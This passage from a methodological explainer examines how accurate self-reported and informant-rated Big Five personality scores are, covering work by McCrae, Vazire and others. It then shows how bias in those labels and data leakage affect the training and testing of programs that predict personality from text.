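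The Estonian and Czech data allowed two tests of the 17 percent figure. The first used ordinary correlations between facets. When the same person rates both anxiety and angry hostility, the two scores correlate partly because both reflect neuroticism and partly because both reflect that rater's bias about neuroticism. When one score comes from the self-report and the other from the informant, only neuroticism itself should make them correlate. Across the 75 pairs of facets within the same domain, correlations within one rater exceeded correlations between raters by an average of .18 in the Estonian sample and .17 in the Czech sample. The Estonian differences ranged from .11 for openness to .24 for conscientiousness.

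The correlations between raters also averaged .18 and .17. So when two facets of the same domain correlate in a single person's questionnaire, about half of the correlation is bias.

The second test used the subtracted scores. Since these contain only domain-level bias and remaining error, two facets of the same domain should correlate .17 / (.17 + .42) = .29. The observed average was .35 in the Estonian sample and .33 in the Czech sample. McCrae and colleagues convincingly explain the higher values. The prediction assumed that self-reports and informant reports would agree at .41, the average for American informants who included friends and co-workers. In the Estonian sample, where most informants were partners or relatives, facet agreement was .49. That leaves .51 for bias and error, so the predicted correlation becomes .18 / .51 = .35.

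They also predicted that bias would account for 13 percent of the variance in answers to a single statement, and found 13 percent in the Estonian sample and 12 percent in the Czech sample. They conclude that about 40 to 50 percent of the variance in a single-source score is true score.

Lengthening the questionnaire would increase the trait's share of the score only slightly, because more statements reduce random error but the respondent's bias affects the new statements too. Even with no random error, a facet score would be only 42 / (42 + 17 + 22) = 52 percent true score. On very short scales, a score from one or two statements may also reflect their particular nuances as much as the broad trait.

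McCrae and colleagues recommend combining ratings from different people instead, because the raters' biases are unrelated and partly cancel. By the figures above, averaging a self-report with one informant report would raise the true-score share of a facet from 42 to about 59 percent.

### Why the bias looks like personality

McCrae and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the subtracted scores and found the Big Five. In both countries, the factors matched the standard American ones at .96 on a similarity index where 1 means an identical pattern. This seems strange at first, because the subtraction was supposed to have removed the traits.

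Their explanation is implicit personality theory, people's assumptions about which characteristics go together. Suppose a neighbour meets Maya while she is waiting for medical results and decides that she is an anxious person. The neighbour will then tend to rate her too high on depression and self-consciousness as well, assuming that anxious people often have those traits. Whatever caused the original mistake, the assumption spreads it across the domain in a predictable way.

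In the 1960s, Passini and Norman asked people to rate complete strangers, and the ratings still produced a version of the five factors. Some of the raters' knowledge of which traits go together may come from language. A thesaurus lists "anxious", "peeved" and "saddened" as synonyms for "distressed", and those are close to the first three neuroticism facets of the NEO.

Individuals probably know the pattern only roughly, and averaging over many people makes it clearer. When McCrae and colleagues drew random groups of 100 Estonians, the similarity index averaged .89, and it rose to .95 with groups of 600. People who are high on the other openness facets tend to have liberal values, but even in the full samples, raters' biases about values did not follow their biases about the rest of openness very closely.

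Flattery seems to be a smaller part of the bias. If some raters are more flattering than others, the subtracted scores should show a stronger general contrast between good and bad traits than the correlations between raters do. The contrast was modestly stronger, accounting for 43 percent of the variance that the five factors explained in the subtracted scores and 33 percent in the correlations between raters. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples with 33,033 people, found that average self-ratings were almost the same as average informant ratings. People therefore do not generally describe themselves more favourably than those close to them do, though friends and spouses may be just as flattering.

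A clean factor structure is therefore no evidence of accuracy. A researcher who finds five factors in a set of self-reports would have found much the same five if the answers had contained nothing but bias. Fang and colleagues advise using factor analysis on answers to individual statements. That can help with random error and badly chosen statements, but for the same reason it can't separate a trait from a bias with the same structure in one person's answers.

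Correlations between raters are evidence that the Big Five are more than a shared assumption about which traits go together. If anxiety and angry hostility were unrelated and people only thought they went together, Maya's rating of her own anxiety should not predict her friend's rating of her hostility. Yet such correlations average about .18, and McCrae and colleagues also found the Big Five when they factor-analysed the correlations between raters.

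A subtler version of the sceptic's idea, that raters' overall impressions distort their facet ratings, is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone's true T scores on the six neuroticism facets are 58, 26, 35, 55, 40 and 50. Two raters might each see all six fairly accurately, form an overall impression of 44, and shift their ratings towards it, raising the 26 and lowering the 58. They would then agree on a connection between the facets that exists only in their impressions. McCrae and colleagues accept that this account, with individual biases added, fits their data.

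They still think the domains are real, partly because women score higher than men on all six facets of neuroticism, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the facets were unrelated. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if women were actually higher only on anxiety, the overall impression of how neurotic they are would also rise, and that would raise their ratings on the other five facets a little. The sizes of the differences would be more informative than their direction, since a sceptic would expect one large difference and five small ones.

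### Are self-reports and informant reports equally accurate?

The close match between the predicted and observed percentages shows that the figures hold in other countries and with a different calculation. It doesn't show that what McCrae calls true score reflects the trait, because all these calculations, like the Trait-Reputation-Identity model, treat what independent raters share as true. They also assume that self-reports and informant reports contain the same amount of true score.

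If self-reports and informant reports don't contain equal shares of true score, the agreement between them is much less informative. We would expect a facet agreement of .44 if both reports were 44 percent true score, but also if self-reports were 60 percent and informant reports 32 percent, since √(.60 × .32) = .44, or the other way round. The average of the two would hardly change, but which one has the 60 percent matters a great deal to anyone using self-reports as labels. If we knew only the agreement of .44 and the retest correlation of .82, the true share of a self-report could be anywhere from 24 to 82 percent.

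The most obvious reason to expect a difference is that people have private feelings. If Maya hides worries from her friends, the calculation would count them as bias even when she reports them accurately.

McCrae and Mõttus reply in *What Personality Scales Measure* that if self-reports reflected an inner personality and informant reports an outer one, two informants would agree with each other more than with the person they are rating. Informants agree about as well with that person as with each other. This is a reasonable test, but it works only if informants make no mistakes in common. Suppose both correlations are .45, and .10 of the agreement between informants comes from an undeserved reputation. Then only 35 percent of the variance in informants' reports would reflect the trait, and about 58 percent of the variance in self-reports would have to reflect it to produce a correlation of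 .45 between the two. In that case, equal correlations would mean that people know themselves better than their friends do.

Evidence from behaviour is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on anyone's questionnaire. McCrae and colleagues cite two studies, by Kolar and others (1996) and by Vazire and Mehl (2008), in which one acquaintance's ratings tended to predict behaviour about as well as self-ratings did. However, other people can see behaviour, so these results are only weak evidence of how well friends can judge someone's hidden worries. The relative accuracy of self-ratings and acquaintance ratings probably differs from trait to trait.

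They also point out that self-reports and spouse ratings are about equally stable over six years. That is weak support, since a bias can be as stable as a trait.

The researchers call their assumption that all traits and all sources contain the same proportions "obviously inaccurate", and McCrae describes the results of the earlier calculations as "rough estimates". They also concede that subtraction fails when an informant knows too little about the person or the person lacks self-insight, because some true score then remains in the difference. Their comparison of ordinary correlations avoids this problem and produced almost exactly the same five factors.

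Shared mistakes would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because the calculation counts them as true score. Couples may be especially likely to share mistakes, since they talk about each other for years.

This makes the difference between .41 and .49 hard to interpret. A self-report is equally accurate whether a husband or a colleague fills in the other questionnaire. The .49 is the better estimate for self-reports if husbands know more, but it is too high if they have absorbed some of their wives' mistakes. Lisà and Kohút's Slovak data don't resolve this. Partners agreed with self-reports no better than friends did (.52 and .53 on average across the five domains) and siblings agreed best (.61), but there were only 72 partners and 66 siblings. Some pairs may also have handed in their questionnaires together, in which case they could have compared answers.

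Hidden feelings bias the estimate of 40 to 50 percent downward, and shared mistakes bias it upward. We cannot tell which effect is larger by comparing two questionnaires.

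## Where people judge themselves well and where others judge better

To find out who is right when Maya and her friends disagree, researchers need evidence of her behavior that doesn't come from asking any of them. A few psychologists have collected such evidence by testing people in a laboratory or recording snippets of their daily lives. Overall, self-ratings and friends' ratings were about equally accurate, but which is more accurate seems to depend on the trait.

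### The self-other knowledge asymmetry model

Some traits are easier to see than others. Anxiety consists mostly of thoughts and feelings, which people can hide, while talkativeness is obvious to others. Traits also differ in evaluativeness, or how much praise or blame they attract. Most people would rather hear that they are quiet than that they are stupid or selfish.

The psychologist Simine Vazire built the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model on these two differences. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to see, such as neuroticism, and that others would be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intellect. She expected both to be accurate on traits that are visible and fairly neutral, such as extraversion.

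The prediction about evaluative traits is based on motivation. In an essay for the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire argues that people have so much at stake in judging themselves that their wishes distort their judgments, though not always flatteringly. They have less at stake in judging their friends, so it is easier to admit that a friend isn't brilliant than that they themselves aren't.

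To test the model, Vazire had 165 volunteers rate themselves and collected ratings of each one from four friends and up to four strangers. Vazire then compared the ratings with the results of tests described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, which showed who took charge. They also had to talk for two minutes about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, on camera and in front of stern-looking experimenters.

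The results matched the predictions. Self-ratings were the most accurate for anxiety, and friends' ratings were the most accurate for intelligence and creativity. Even strangers rated extraversion about as accurately as friends and the volunteers themselves did.

However, these tests cover only part of the Big Five. None of them measures kindness or tidiness, and a person who is nervous about discussing their body on camera may not worry much in everyday life. In a later project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, Vazire calls the laboratory evidence for the claim about evaluative traits "preliminary".

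Later tests gave the model mixed support. *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) compared ratings of 87 people by themselves, their acquaintances and strangers with two days of audio recordings, and found only modest effects. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) gave ability tests to 448 Austrian pupils aged about 14 or 18. As the model would suggest, only the pupils could judge how well they managed their own emotions, and among the 14-year-olds only classmates could judge verbal intelligence. But the pupils judged their own creativity with some accuracy, although Vazire had found it to be a blind spot.

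Hofer, Langmann and colleagues tested 175 young adults and found that participants were the best judges of most of their own abilities. But only informants could judge their verbal intelligence, and only strangers who had met them on a three-minute speed date could judge their spatial intelligence. The spatial result may be a fluke, since it's hard to see how anyone could pick up that ability on a speed date. Neither an ability's importance to people's self-worth nor its visibility to strangers explained who judged it best. So people may well have blind spots, but for different reasons than Vazire proposed.

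### Four days of recorded life

*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) provides the most direct comparison for everyday behaviour. Vazire and Mehl first asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict their own behaviour and that of others they know well. The residents expected people to be better judges of themselves for 24 of 25 behaviours, all except laughing.

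Vazire and Mehl then had 80 students rate how much they did various things compared with the average person. Each student nominated three people who knew them well, mostly friends, parents and romantic partners, and about three-quarters of these informants rated the student on the same things. The students wore a small recorder from Friday to Tuesday. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, without the students knowing when, and produced about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants listened to the recordings and noted what the student was doing, such as talking, watching television or attending a class.

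Accuracy here is the correlation between a rating and how often the behaviour appeared in the recordings. The informant figures use the average rating from each student's informants.

| Behaviour | Self-rating | Informants' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Crying | .18 | .16 |
| Spending time with others | .14 | .36 |
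| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Average of 20 behaviours | .26 | .26 |

Neither self-ratings nor informants' ratings were more accurate overall, and both average correlations are low. A correlation of .26 explains about 7 percent of the differences in behaviour. Averaging several informants' ratings made little difference, since a single friend's ratings correlated .23 with behaviour. Both kinds of rating are probably more accurate than these figures suggest, because four days is a short sample of a person's life and "the average person" is a vague standard.

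The two kinds of rating also contained different information. Self-ratings improved on predictions from informants' ratings for seven of the 20 behaviours, and informants' ratings improved on predictions from self-ratings for seven.

The differences for single behaviours are much less certain. Only three were statistically significant (arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one), and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one by chance. The students' advantage on arguing is especially doubtful because arguments appeared in only 0.2 percent of the recordings, or less than one recording per student. The advantage also goes against the SOKA model, under which friends should judge arguing better because it is unflattering.

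The design favoured the students in some ways and the informants in others. The students rated themselves just before the recording started, so they could have acted to match their ratings. Many informants were parents or friends from home, who had little chance to see what the students did at college. On the other hand, a microphone picks up only outward behaviour, so the recordings are little help in measuring neuroticism. Crying, the closest of the 20 behaviours to neuroticism, appeared in only one recording in a thousand.

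In earlier laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review, informants predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did. Kolar and others compared ratings with coded behaviour and found average correlations of .44 for informants and .28 for self-reports. Levesque and Kenny found that ratings by people who had only just met someone correlated .65 with that person's extraverted behaviour, compared with .39 for self-ratings. Self-ratings did better in studies of daily life that used people's own later reports as the criterion. This criterion unfairly favours self-ratings, because someone who wrongly thinks of themselves as cheerful will probably also report cheerful moods.

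### Predicting grades, jobs and health

Researchers can also check ratings against outcomes that matter in themselves. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples with 44,178 people. Ratings by other people predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and they added information that the self-ratings lacked. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, reached the same conclusion about job performance in a separate meta-analysis. They argue that psychologists had underestimated how well personality predicts performance because nearly all the earlier evidence available for comparison came from self-reports.

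Part of this advantage, as with the Trait-Reputation-Identity results, may come from using a supervisor's opinion to measure job performance, since a colleague who rates someone's conscientiousness probably knows whether the boss is pleased with them. This is less of a problem with grades, although classmates often know one another's grades.

Health outcomes are a cleaner test because measurements such as heart scans don't include a spouse's opinion. In one study that Vazire and Mehl cite, spouses' ratings of how well heart-failure patients could cope predicted survival over four years better than the patients' own ratings alone. In another, spouses' ratings of patients' hostility were related to calcium deposits in the coronary arteries, but the patients' self-ratings were not. These results concern only one or two narrow characteristics.

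There is still a strong case for self-report. Connelly and Ones favour observers, but they note that personality traits predict occupational attainment, divorce and mortality, and that researchers in these fields typically measure personality with a single self-report questionnaire. If self-reports reflected only self-image, they probably would not be related to how long people live. In the recording study, one self-rating was as accurate as the average of two or three informants' ratings on outward behaviour, which friends can easily see. Self-reports presumably do better on inner life, where friends have to guess. *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* describes people's views of their own personalities as "largely accurate" but with important omissions.

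People also seem to distinguish between their own traits more than their peers do. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality* reports that neuroticism and agreeableness correlated −.29 in self-ratings and −.43 in peer ratings, across 12 samples. Apparently, peers more readily assume that an anxious person is also disagreeable. If so, self-reports have better discriminant validity for this pair of traits, and a program trained on peer ratings would have more trouble telling them apart.

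### How answers go wrong

People also have to turn what they know about themselves into answers, and several habits can distort the result. On the four-statement scales in Johnson's questionnaire, a habit that shifts every answer by one point would move a person's total by 4 points. With the standard deviation of 4 from the earlier example, that is 10 T-score points, enough to take someone from average to the 84th percentile. This calculation doesn't show how common such habits are.

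Socially desirable answering means choosing the answer that makes one look good. Few people strongly agree with the item "Use others for my own ends", and some of those who don't strongly agree do use others. This isn't always dishonest, since people also like to think well of themselves.

Vazire and Mehl's data give a rough idea of how much people flatter themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "the same as the average person", students gave themselves an average of 5.41 for laughing and 3.16 for arguing. Unless these students really did laugh more and argue less than average, they were rating themselves too favourably. But their informants rated them almost as favourably, at 5.24 and 3.39, so only about 0.2 points of each difference from 4 is specific to the self-ratings.

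Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit called acquiescence. They may be polite, unsure or in a hurry, and agreeing takes less thought than disagreeing. This bias cancels out on Johnson's gregariousness scale, which has two reverse-keyed statements, but not on the anxiety scale, where someone who agrees one point too strongly with every statement gains 10 T-score points. The labels for these two traits can therefore differ in quality even when they come from the same person.

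People answer statements like "Work hard" by comparing themselves with those around them, as in the example of Maya's silent family. Hostos Community College calls this the reference group effect, and it can cause large errors. If Maya's true T score for conscientiousness is 60, but her colleagues also average 60 and she compares herself only with them, she will describe herself as average and score about 50.

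Informant reports don't necessarily fix this. A colleague who rates Maya may well compare her with the same hard-working office and also call her average. The two would agree on the wrong answer, and McCrae's method would count their shared mistake as true score. Vazire and Mehl suggest asking instead how often someone does something, but note that people find such frequencies hard to estimate.

A careless respondent who clicks through the questionnaire's 120 statements for course credit, without reading them properly, might strongly agree with both "Love large parties" and "Avoid crowds". People who answer at random average 3 per statement and can expect a total of about 12 on any four-statement scale, whatever their personality, so a shy person's score will be too high and an outgoing person's too low. If one in ten people in a dataset answered at random, and their scores had the same average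 and spread as everyone else's, any correlation with the scores would shrink by a tenth, for example from .40 to .36.

Faking is deliberate and happens mostly when something depends on the result. Anyone applying for a job can guess the best answers to "Work hard" and "Waste my time". Reverse-keyed statements don't prevent this, because a faker can read them and disagree. An applicant who improves all four answers by one point gains the full 10 T-score points. Faking makes the labels less useful for telling applicants apart because some people fake a lot and others not at all. If every applicant gained the same 10 points, their ranking would stay the same.

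Faking to get a job is unlikely to have affected the common text datasets much. The students behind the Essays corpus weren't applying for anything, and myPersonality's users took the tests out of curiosity. PANDORA's scores are a little more doubtful, since its users chose to post their results in public and may have kept embarrassing ones to themselves. Faking would be a much bigger problem for an employer who trained a program on job applicants' questionnaires.

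### Equal averages and inaccurate individuals

In the meta-analysis of 152 samples described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that self-reports and informant reports differed by an average of −.038 standard deviations, or less than half a T-score point. This small difference seems to show that self-reports are not seriously biased.

But an average rating can be accurate even when nearly every individual rating is wrong. In this invented example, four people rate their own kindness, and a friend also rates each of them.

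| Person | Actual T score | Self-rating | Friend's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Ben | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Carla | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Dev | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The self-ratings have the right average because Ana thinks too well of herself and Dev is too modest, so their errors cancel. But the self-ratings have a correlation of 0 with the actual scores. The friends rate everyone 5 points too high, which keeps everyone in the right order and gives their ratings a correlation of 1 with the actual scores. The friends' ratings are therefore perfect labels for a program learning to tell kind writers from unkind ones, while the self-ratings are useless for that purpose.

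Vazire reports in *Knowing Others and Being Known* that for very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence and attractiveness, some people overestimated themselves, others underestimated themselves, and their self-views had "almost no relationship to reality". Their friends and relatives often rated them higher than they rated themselves, but still rated the smartest people as smarter than the rest. Vazire's doctoral dissertation, *The person from the inside and outside*, also found that people saw themselves more negatively than others saw them.

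Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that people, on average, rate themselves no more generously than their friends rate them, but it gives no reason to think that Maya's score is right.

### Which self-report labels to trust

Self-report labels are probably most trustworthy for neuroticism, because people know whether they lie awake worrying and others often don't. The direct evidence supports this but is limited, coming mainly from how people behaved during one stressful speech. Friends become somewhat better judges as they get closer. Connelly and Ones found that intimacy improved others' accuracy on hard-to-see traits more than the amount of contact did. The label is probably weaker for the angry hostility facet, because a bad temper is visible to others and embarrassing to admit.

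Extraversion labels are also fairly good, though self-reports have no special advantage there. The trait is easy to see, and being high or low in it isn't very embarrassing. Some disagreements about extraversion may be about neuroticism. In an example of Vazire's, Laura says she is shy but her friends disagree. She probably talks a lot and feels nervous while doing it, which would make her high in both traits. Friends' judgments of how much time someone spends with other people matched the recordings better than the person's own judgments did (.36 against .14).

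Openness should be split because people judge some parts of it better than others. Self-report is a reasonable choice for the private side, such as daydreams and a love of art, which is hard for others to see and fairly neutral in social desirability. People judge their own cleverness and originality less reliably. However, most of the evidence for this comes from intelligence tests, and NEO items measure whether people enjoy ideas, not whether they are good at them.

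Self-report labels for conscientiousness deserve more suspicion than they usually get. People want to look hard-working and compare themselves with people they know, and other people's ratings predict their grades and job performance better than their own do. In the recording study, students' ratings of themselves correlated at only .07 with how often they attended class, compared with .33 for informants' ratings.

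Agreeableness labels are probably the least trustworthy, because hardly anyone wants to think of themselves as unkind, and people who are unkind may not notice. Vazire's early analyses of recorded moral behaviour suggested that self-reports of such behaviour may be inaccurate. Informants aren't an easy replacement, because people hide their worst behaviour from others too. Connelly and Ones found that close friends were only slightly better than more distant ones at judging highly evaluative traits such as agreeableness.

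## What errors in the labels do to a text model

Errors in questionnaire scores affect a text model both when it learns from the scores and when researchers test it against them. With enough data, a model can learn a trait well from inaccurate labels, but testing it against those labels can make it look worse than a model that has partly learned people's mistakes about themselves.

### The label equation

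A self-report label is a sum of three parts:

S = √t · T + √b · B + √e · E

S is the writer's questionnaire score, T is the trait, B is the writer's method bias and E is random error, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The lowercase letters are the shares of the score's variance that come from the trait, bias and error, and they add up to 1. The equation uses their square roots because multiplying a part by √t multiplies its variance by t.

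McCrae uses this kind of equation to simulate questionnaire scores and assumes that its parts are unrelated. This is a simplification, because trait and bias can be related, for example if very kind people tend to be modest about their kindness. *Using multi-rater and test-retest data to detect overlap* (Henry, Wood and colleagues, 2024) divides scores into six parts instead of three. One of the extra parts is error that affects all of a person's answers on the same day, such as the effect of a bad mood.

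For illustration, let t = .45, b = .40 and e = .15. These round numbers are close to estimates from comparisons of self-reports with friends' reports, but they don't describe any particular dataset. The three weights are then about .67, .63 and .39.

Suppose Maya's extraversion is average (T = 0), but she thinks of herself as outgoing (B = 1.2) and filled in the questionnaire on a cheerful day (E = 0.6). Her label is .67 × 0 + .63 × 1.2 + .39 × 0.6, or about 1.0, which is a T score of 60. A program trained on her blog would receive the score of 60 but not the three values behind it.

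### How well a perfect program would score

Under these assumptions, the correlation between a text score X and the label is a weighted sum of its correlations with the three parts:

r(X, S) = √t · r(X, T) + √b · r(X, B) + √e · r(X, E)

The last term is normally zero, because a slip on the questionnaire has nothing to do with what the person wrote on another day. If the program has also learned none of the bias, only the first term is left:

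r(X, S) = √t · r(X, T)

By the attenuation formula, the program's correlation with the labels equals its correlation with the trait multiplied by √t. Since no correlation can be higher than 1, a program that measures only the trait can correlate with the labels at √t at most, which is .67 when t = .45. A program that measured everyone's extraversion perfectly would therefore explain only 45 percent of the variance in the labels, and its developers would probably conclude that it needed more work.

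Researchers know that unreliable labels lower correlations, but they usually correct only for random error. The retest reliability in this example is t + b = .85, which suggests a correlation ceiling of √.85 = .92. That ceiling is right for a program that predicts everything stable in the label, including the writer's mistakes, but much too high for one that measures only the trait. McCrae warns that leaving method bias out of such a model will probably exaggerate the importance of the true score.

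Lynn, Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2020), in *Hierarchical Modeling for User Personality Prediction*, trained a neural network on myPersonality users' status updates and reported a correlation of .626 for openness. They had corrected this figure for unreliability, assuming reliabilities of .70 and .77, so the observed correlation was about .626 × √(.70 × .77) = .46. The correction is standard and they state it openly, but it doesn't remove users' biases in rating themselves, so .626 isn't an estimate of how closely the network's predictions track openness.

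If a program's scores correlate .40 with the labels, a respectable result for text, their correlation with the trait depends on how much of the bias the program has learned. If it has learned none of the bias, its scores correlate .40 / .67 = .60 with the trait. If it has learned only the bias, they correlate zero with the trait and .40 / .63 = .63 with the bias. If it has learned the two in the same proportions as they occur in the label, they correlate .32 with the trait. A published table would show .40 in all three cases.

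### Why training is more forgiving than testing

Programs that predict a continuous score usually learn by minimising squared error, the squared difference between each prediction and its label. Suppose three students have labels of 50, 60 and 70 (T scores), but the program can't tell their essays apart and so must give all three the same prediction. Predicting 60 gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which total 200, while predicting 65 gives 225, 25 and 25, which total 275. The average label always gives the smallest total, so with enough data the program learns the average label of people who write in a given way, which statisticians call the expected label given the text.

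Random errors cancel in an average. If one student scores too high after ticking the wrong box and another scores too low because of a bad mood, neither has much influence among thousands of students. According to *Noise2Noise* (2018), a network can learn to clean up grainy images even if the target images are grainy too, as long as the errors average zero. If the errors are also unrelated to one another, the expected squared error of an average is the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples. Random error in the example label has a standard deviation of 3.9 T-score points, which shrinks to about 0.4 points when averaged over 100 people who write alike.

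Some of the bias cancels in the same way. If people who write like Maya are as likely to underrate their extraversion as to overrate it, their average label will be right. Only bias that goes with a particular way of writing remains:

expected label = √t · (expected trait) + √b · (expected bias)

Both expectations are averages over people who write that way. For example, if people who overrate their own kindness also like to write about how much they do for their friends, the average agreeableness label for people who write about this will be too high. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the program only learns the inflated average more precisely.

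The same thing can happen with labels unrelated to personality. *The Blessing and the Curse of the Noise behind Facial Landmark Annotations* (2020) explains that when people mark points on photographs, such as the corner of an eye, a network trained with squared error produces roughly the average of their marks. That average is correct if errors to the left and right balance out, but if everyone clicked too far to the left, the network would learn to do the same.

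A program can therefore measure a trait better than the labels it was trained on do. In the example, the labels correlate .67 with the trait, but a program trained on many thousands of them, and on writing that didn't reflect the biases, could correlate .80 with it. Testing the program against the labels would not reveal this, as the following invented programs show.

| What the program has learned | Correlation with the trait | Correlation with the bias | Correlation with the label |
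|---|---|---|---|
| The trait, perfectly | 1.00 | 0 | .67 |
| The trait, well | .80 | 0 | .54 |
| The trait, less well, and some bias | .60 | .40 | .66 |
| The bias, perfectly | 0 | 1.00 | .63 |
| Everything stable in the label | .73 | .69 | .92 |

The program in the second row measures the trait better than the questionnaire does, but it has the lowest score. The program in the third row measures the trait worse than the questionnaire does, but it scores almost as high as a program that measures the trait perfectly. The program in the fourth row would look very successful even though it has learned nothing about the trait.

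Testing a program on new people shows whether it has learned something general, but it doesn't remove the bias in the questionnaire scores. The new people's scores are biased in the same ways, so a program that has learned how self-flattering people write will still score well. To find out which program predicts personality best, researchers need a source with different errors, such as friends' reports or records of behaviour.

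Random error is easier to reduce. Since it matters less in training than in testing, it makes sense to train on many less reliable labels and test on a smaller set of more reliable ones. Lynn and colleagues trained on 61,746 users who had answered 20 to 100 questionnaire items and tested on 1,943 users who had all completed the 100-item version, which has less random error.

All this depends on having enough data. In a sample of 250 people, few write alike, so the program has little to average over. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, a review of 220 papers by Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), notes that a sufficiently complex program can fit even random labels perfectly, but what it has learned will then be useless for anyone new.

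### What a median split costs

Researchers who test against median-split labels often report accuracy, the percentage of labels the program gets right. The ceiling then takes a different form.

Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, give the formula needed to work it out. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the probability that a person is above the median on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π, where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The probability of being below the median on both is the same. Adding the two gives the probability that the program's label matches the questionnaire's:

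agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This is 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, when r is 0, and 100 percent when r is 1. The results below use the illustrative shares.

| What predicts the label | Correlation with the full score | Matching high/low labels |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| The program from the earlier example | .40 | 63% |
| A perfect reader of the trait | .67 | 73% |
| The same person retaking the questionnaire | .85 | 82% |
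| A perfect reader of trait and bias | .92 | 87% |

A perfect reader of the trait would thus mispredict more than a quarter of the labels. Most of these mismatches, but not all, involve people near the middle. Writers who are a full standard deviation above average in extraversion have questionnaire scores that average .67 standard deviations above the mean, but bias and random error spread the scores around that point with a standard deviation of .74. About 18 percent of these clearly extraverted writers therefore score below the median and are labeled "low". The same happens to about a third of writers who are half a standard deviation above average.

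The split also throws away information the questionnaire collected. Vargha and colleagues show that splitting one of two scores at the median multiplies their correlation by .798. The perfect reader's correlation of .67 falls to .54, and the explained variance falls by 36 percent. If both scores are split, a correlation of .67 falls to .47 and one of .40 falls to .26. Multiplying by .798 twice, as an older textbook formula did, is wrong because two identical sets of scores still agree perfectly after both are split.

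Splitting the scores into classes also makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. Raising the correlation from .40 to .67 nearly triples the explained variance, from 16 to 45 percent, but raises accuracy by only 10 percentage points. On a test set of a few hundred people, chance could produce a difference almost that large.

### Accuracies above 73 percent

Most published results for the Essays corpus are well below the ceiling. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, put the usual accuracy at 55 to 65 percent. *HyperPersona* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 63 percent over the five traits for a program that represents each essay as a network of words and sentences, compared with 58 to 62 percent for seven earlier programs. By the formula above, a correlation of about .40 would give an accuracy of 63 percent.

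*Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (2023) lists one far higher result, an average accuracy of 80.9 percent for HPMN, a program that combines a language model with lists of personality-related words. That figure comes from HPMN's own paper. In the same comparison, an ordinary language model trained on the essays got 57.3 percent, and ChatGPT, which was not trained on them, got about 58 percent.

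An accuracy of 80.9 percent corresponds to a correlation of about .83 with the full score. If retest reliability is .85, students who took the questionnaire twice would get the same high or low label about 82 percent of the time. HPMN would therefore have to predict students' labels from an essay almost as well as a second questionnaire would.

A program that learned the students' biases as well as their traits could in principle reach 87 percent. But the other programs trained on the same essays and labels could have learned those biases too, and they stayed around 60 percent.

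The value of t could also be higher than .45. Comparisons between self-reports and friends' reports don't rule this out, because they don't show which of the two is more accurate. A program that had learned only the trait could reach 80.9 percent only if t were at least .68, and even then it would have to read the trait perfectly from about 20 minutes of writing.

Luck probably does not explain the 81 percent accuracy, though it can explain some surprising results. *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* uses a tenth of the essays for testing, or about 247. A program with a real accuracy of 63 percent will usually score between 57 and 69 percent on that many essays. It could not plausibly score 81 percent on a test set of that size, least of all as an average over five traits. The same paper also uses tweets by 294 people, which leaves only about 30 people for testing. With so few, the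 same program would usually score between 46 and 80 percent, so a very high accuracy would mean little.

Di Cursi and colleagues write that figures of around 80 percent on this corpus appear inflated, and they are probably right. The usual suspected cause is leakage, where information about the test labels reaches the program in a way that wouldn't be possible in real use.

Leakage can happen when the same person's writing is in both the training data and the test data. The program can then identify the writer, perhaps from a boyfriend's name, and repeat that writer's label from the training data. Novikov and colleagues suspect this risk in the Essays corpus because the papers describing its origin report at least two essays per student. *HyperPersona* reports that just over 1,200 students wrote the essays, but Di Cursi and colleagues count 2,467 essays by 2,467 people. If the lower number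 is right, researchers who split the corpus by essay, without checking who wrote each one, may well be testing on people whose writing is also in the training data.

*Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) shows how much scores can depend on whether a program is tested on people it was trained on. The program's F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, was 73 to 78 percent when recordings of the same people could be in both the training and test data. When the researchers kept the test participants out of the training data, the scores fell to 63 to 74 percent.

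Some texts contain the label. *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024) describes posts in the popular Myers-Briggs datasets where people state their own type. The researchers removed these sentences by hand. Test labels can also leak into the model during data preparation, for example if researchers use everyone's labels to choose the most informative words and only then set some people aside for testing. Of the 220 papers that Novikov and colleagues reviewed, only 44 explicitly described separate stages for training the model, adjusting its settings and testing it.

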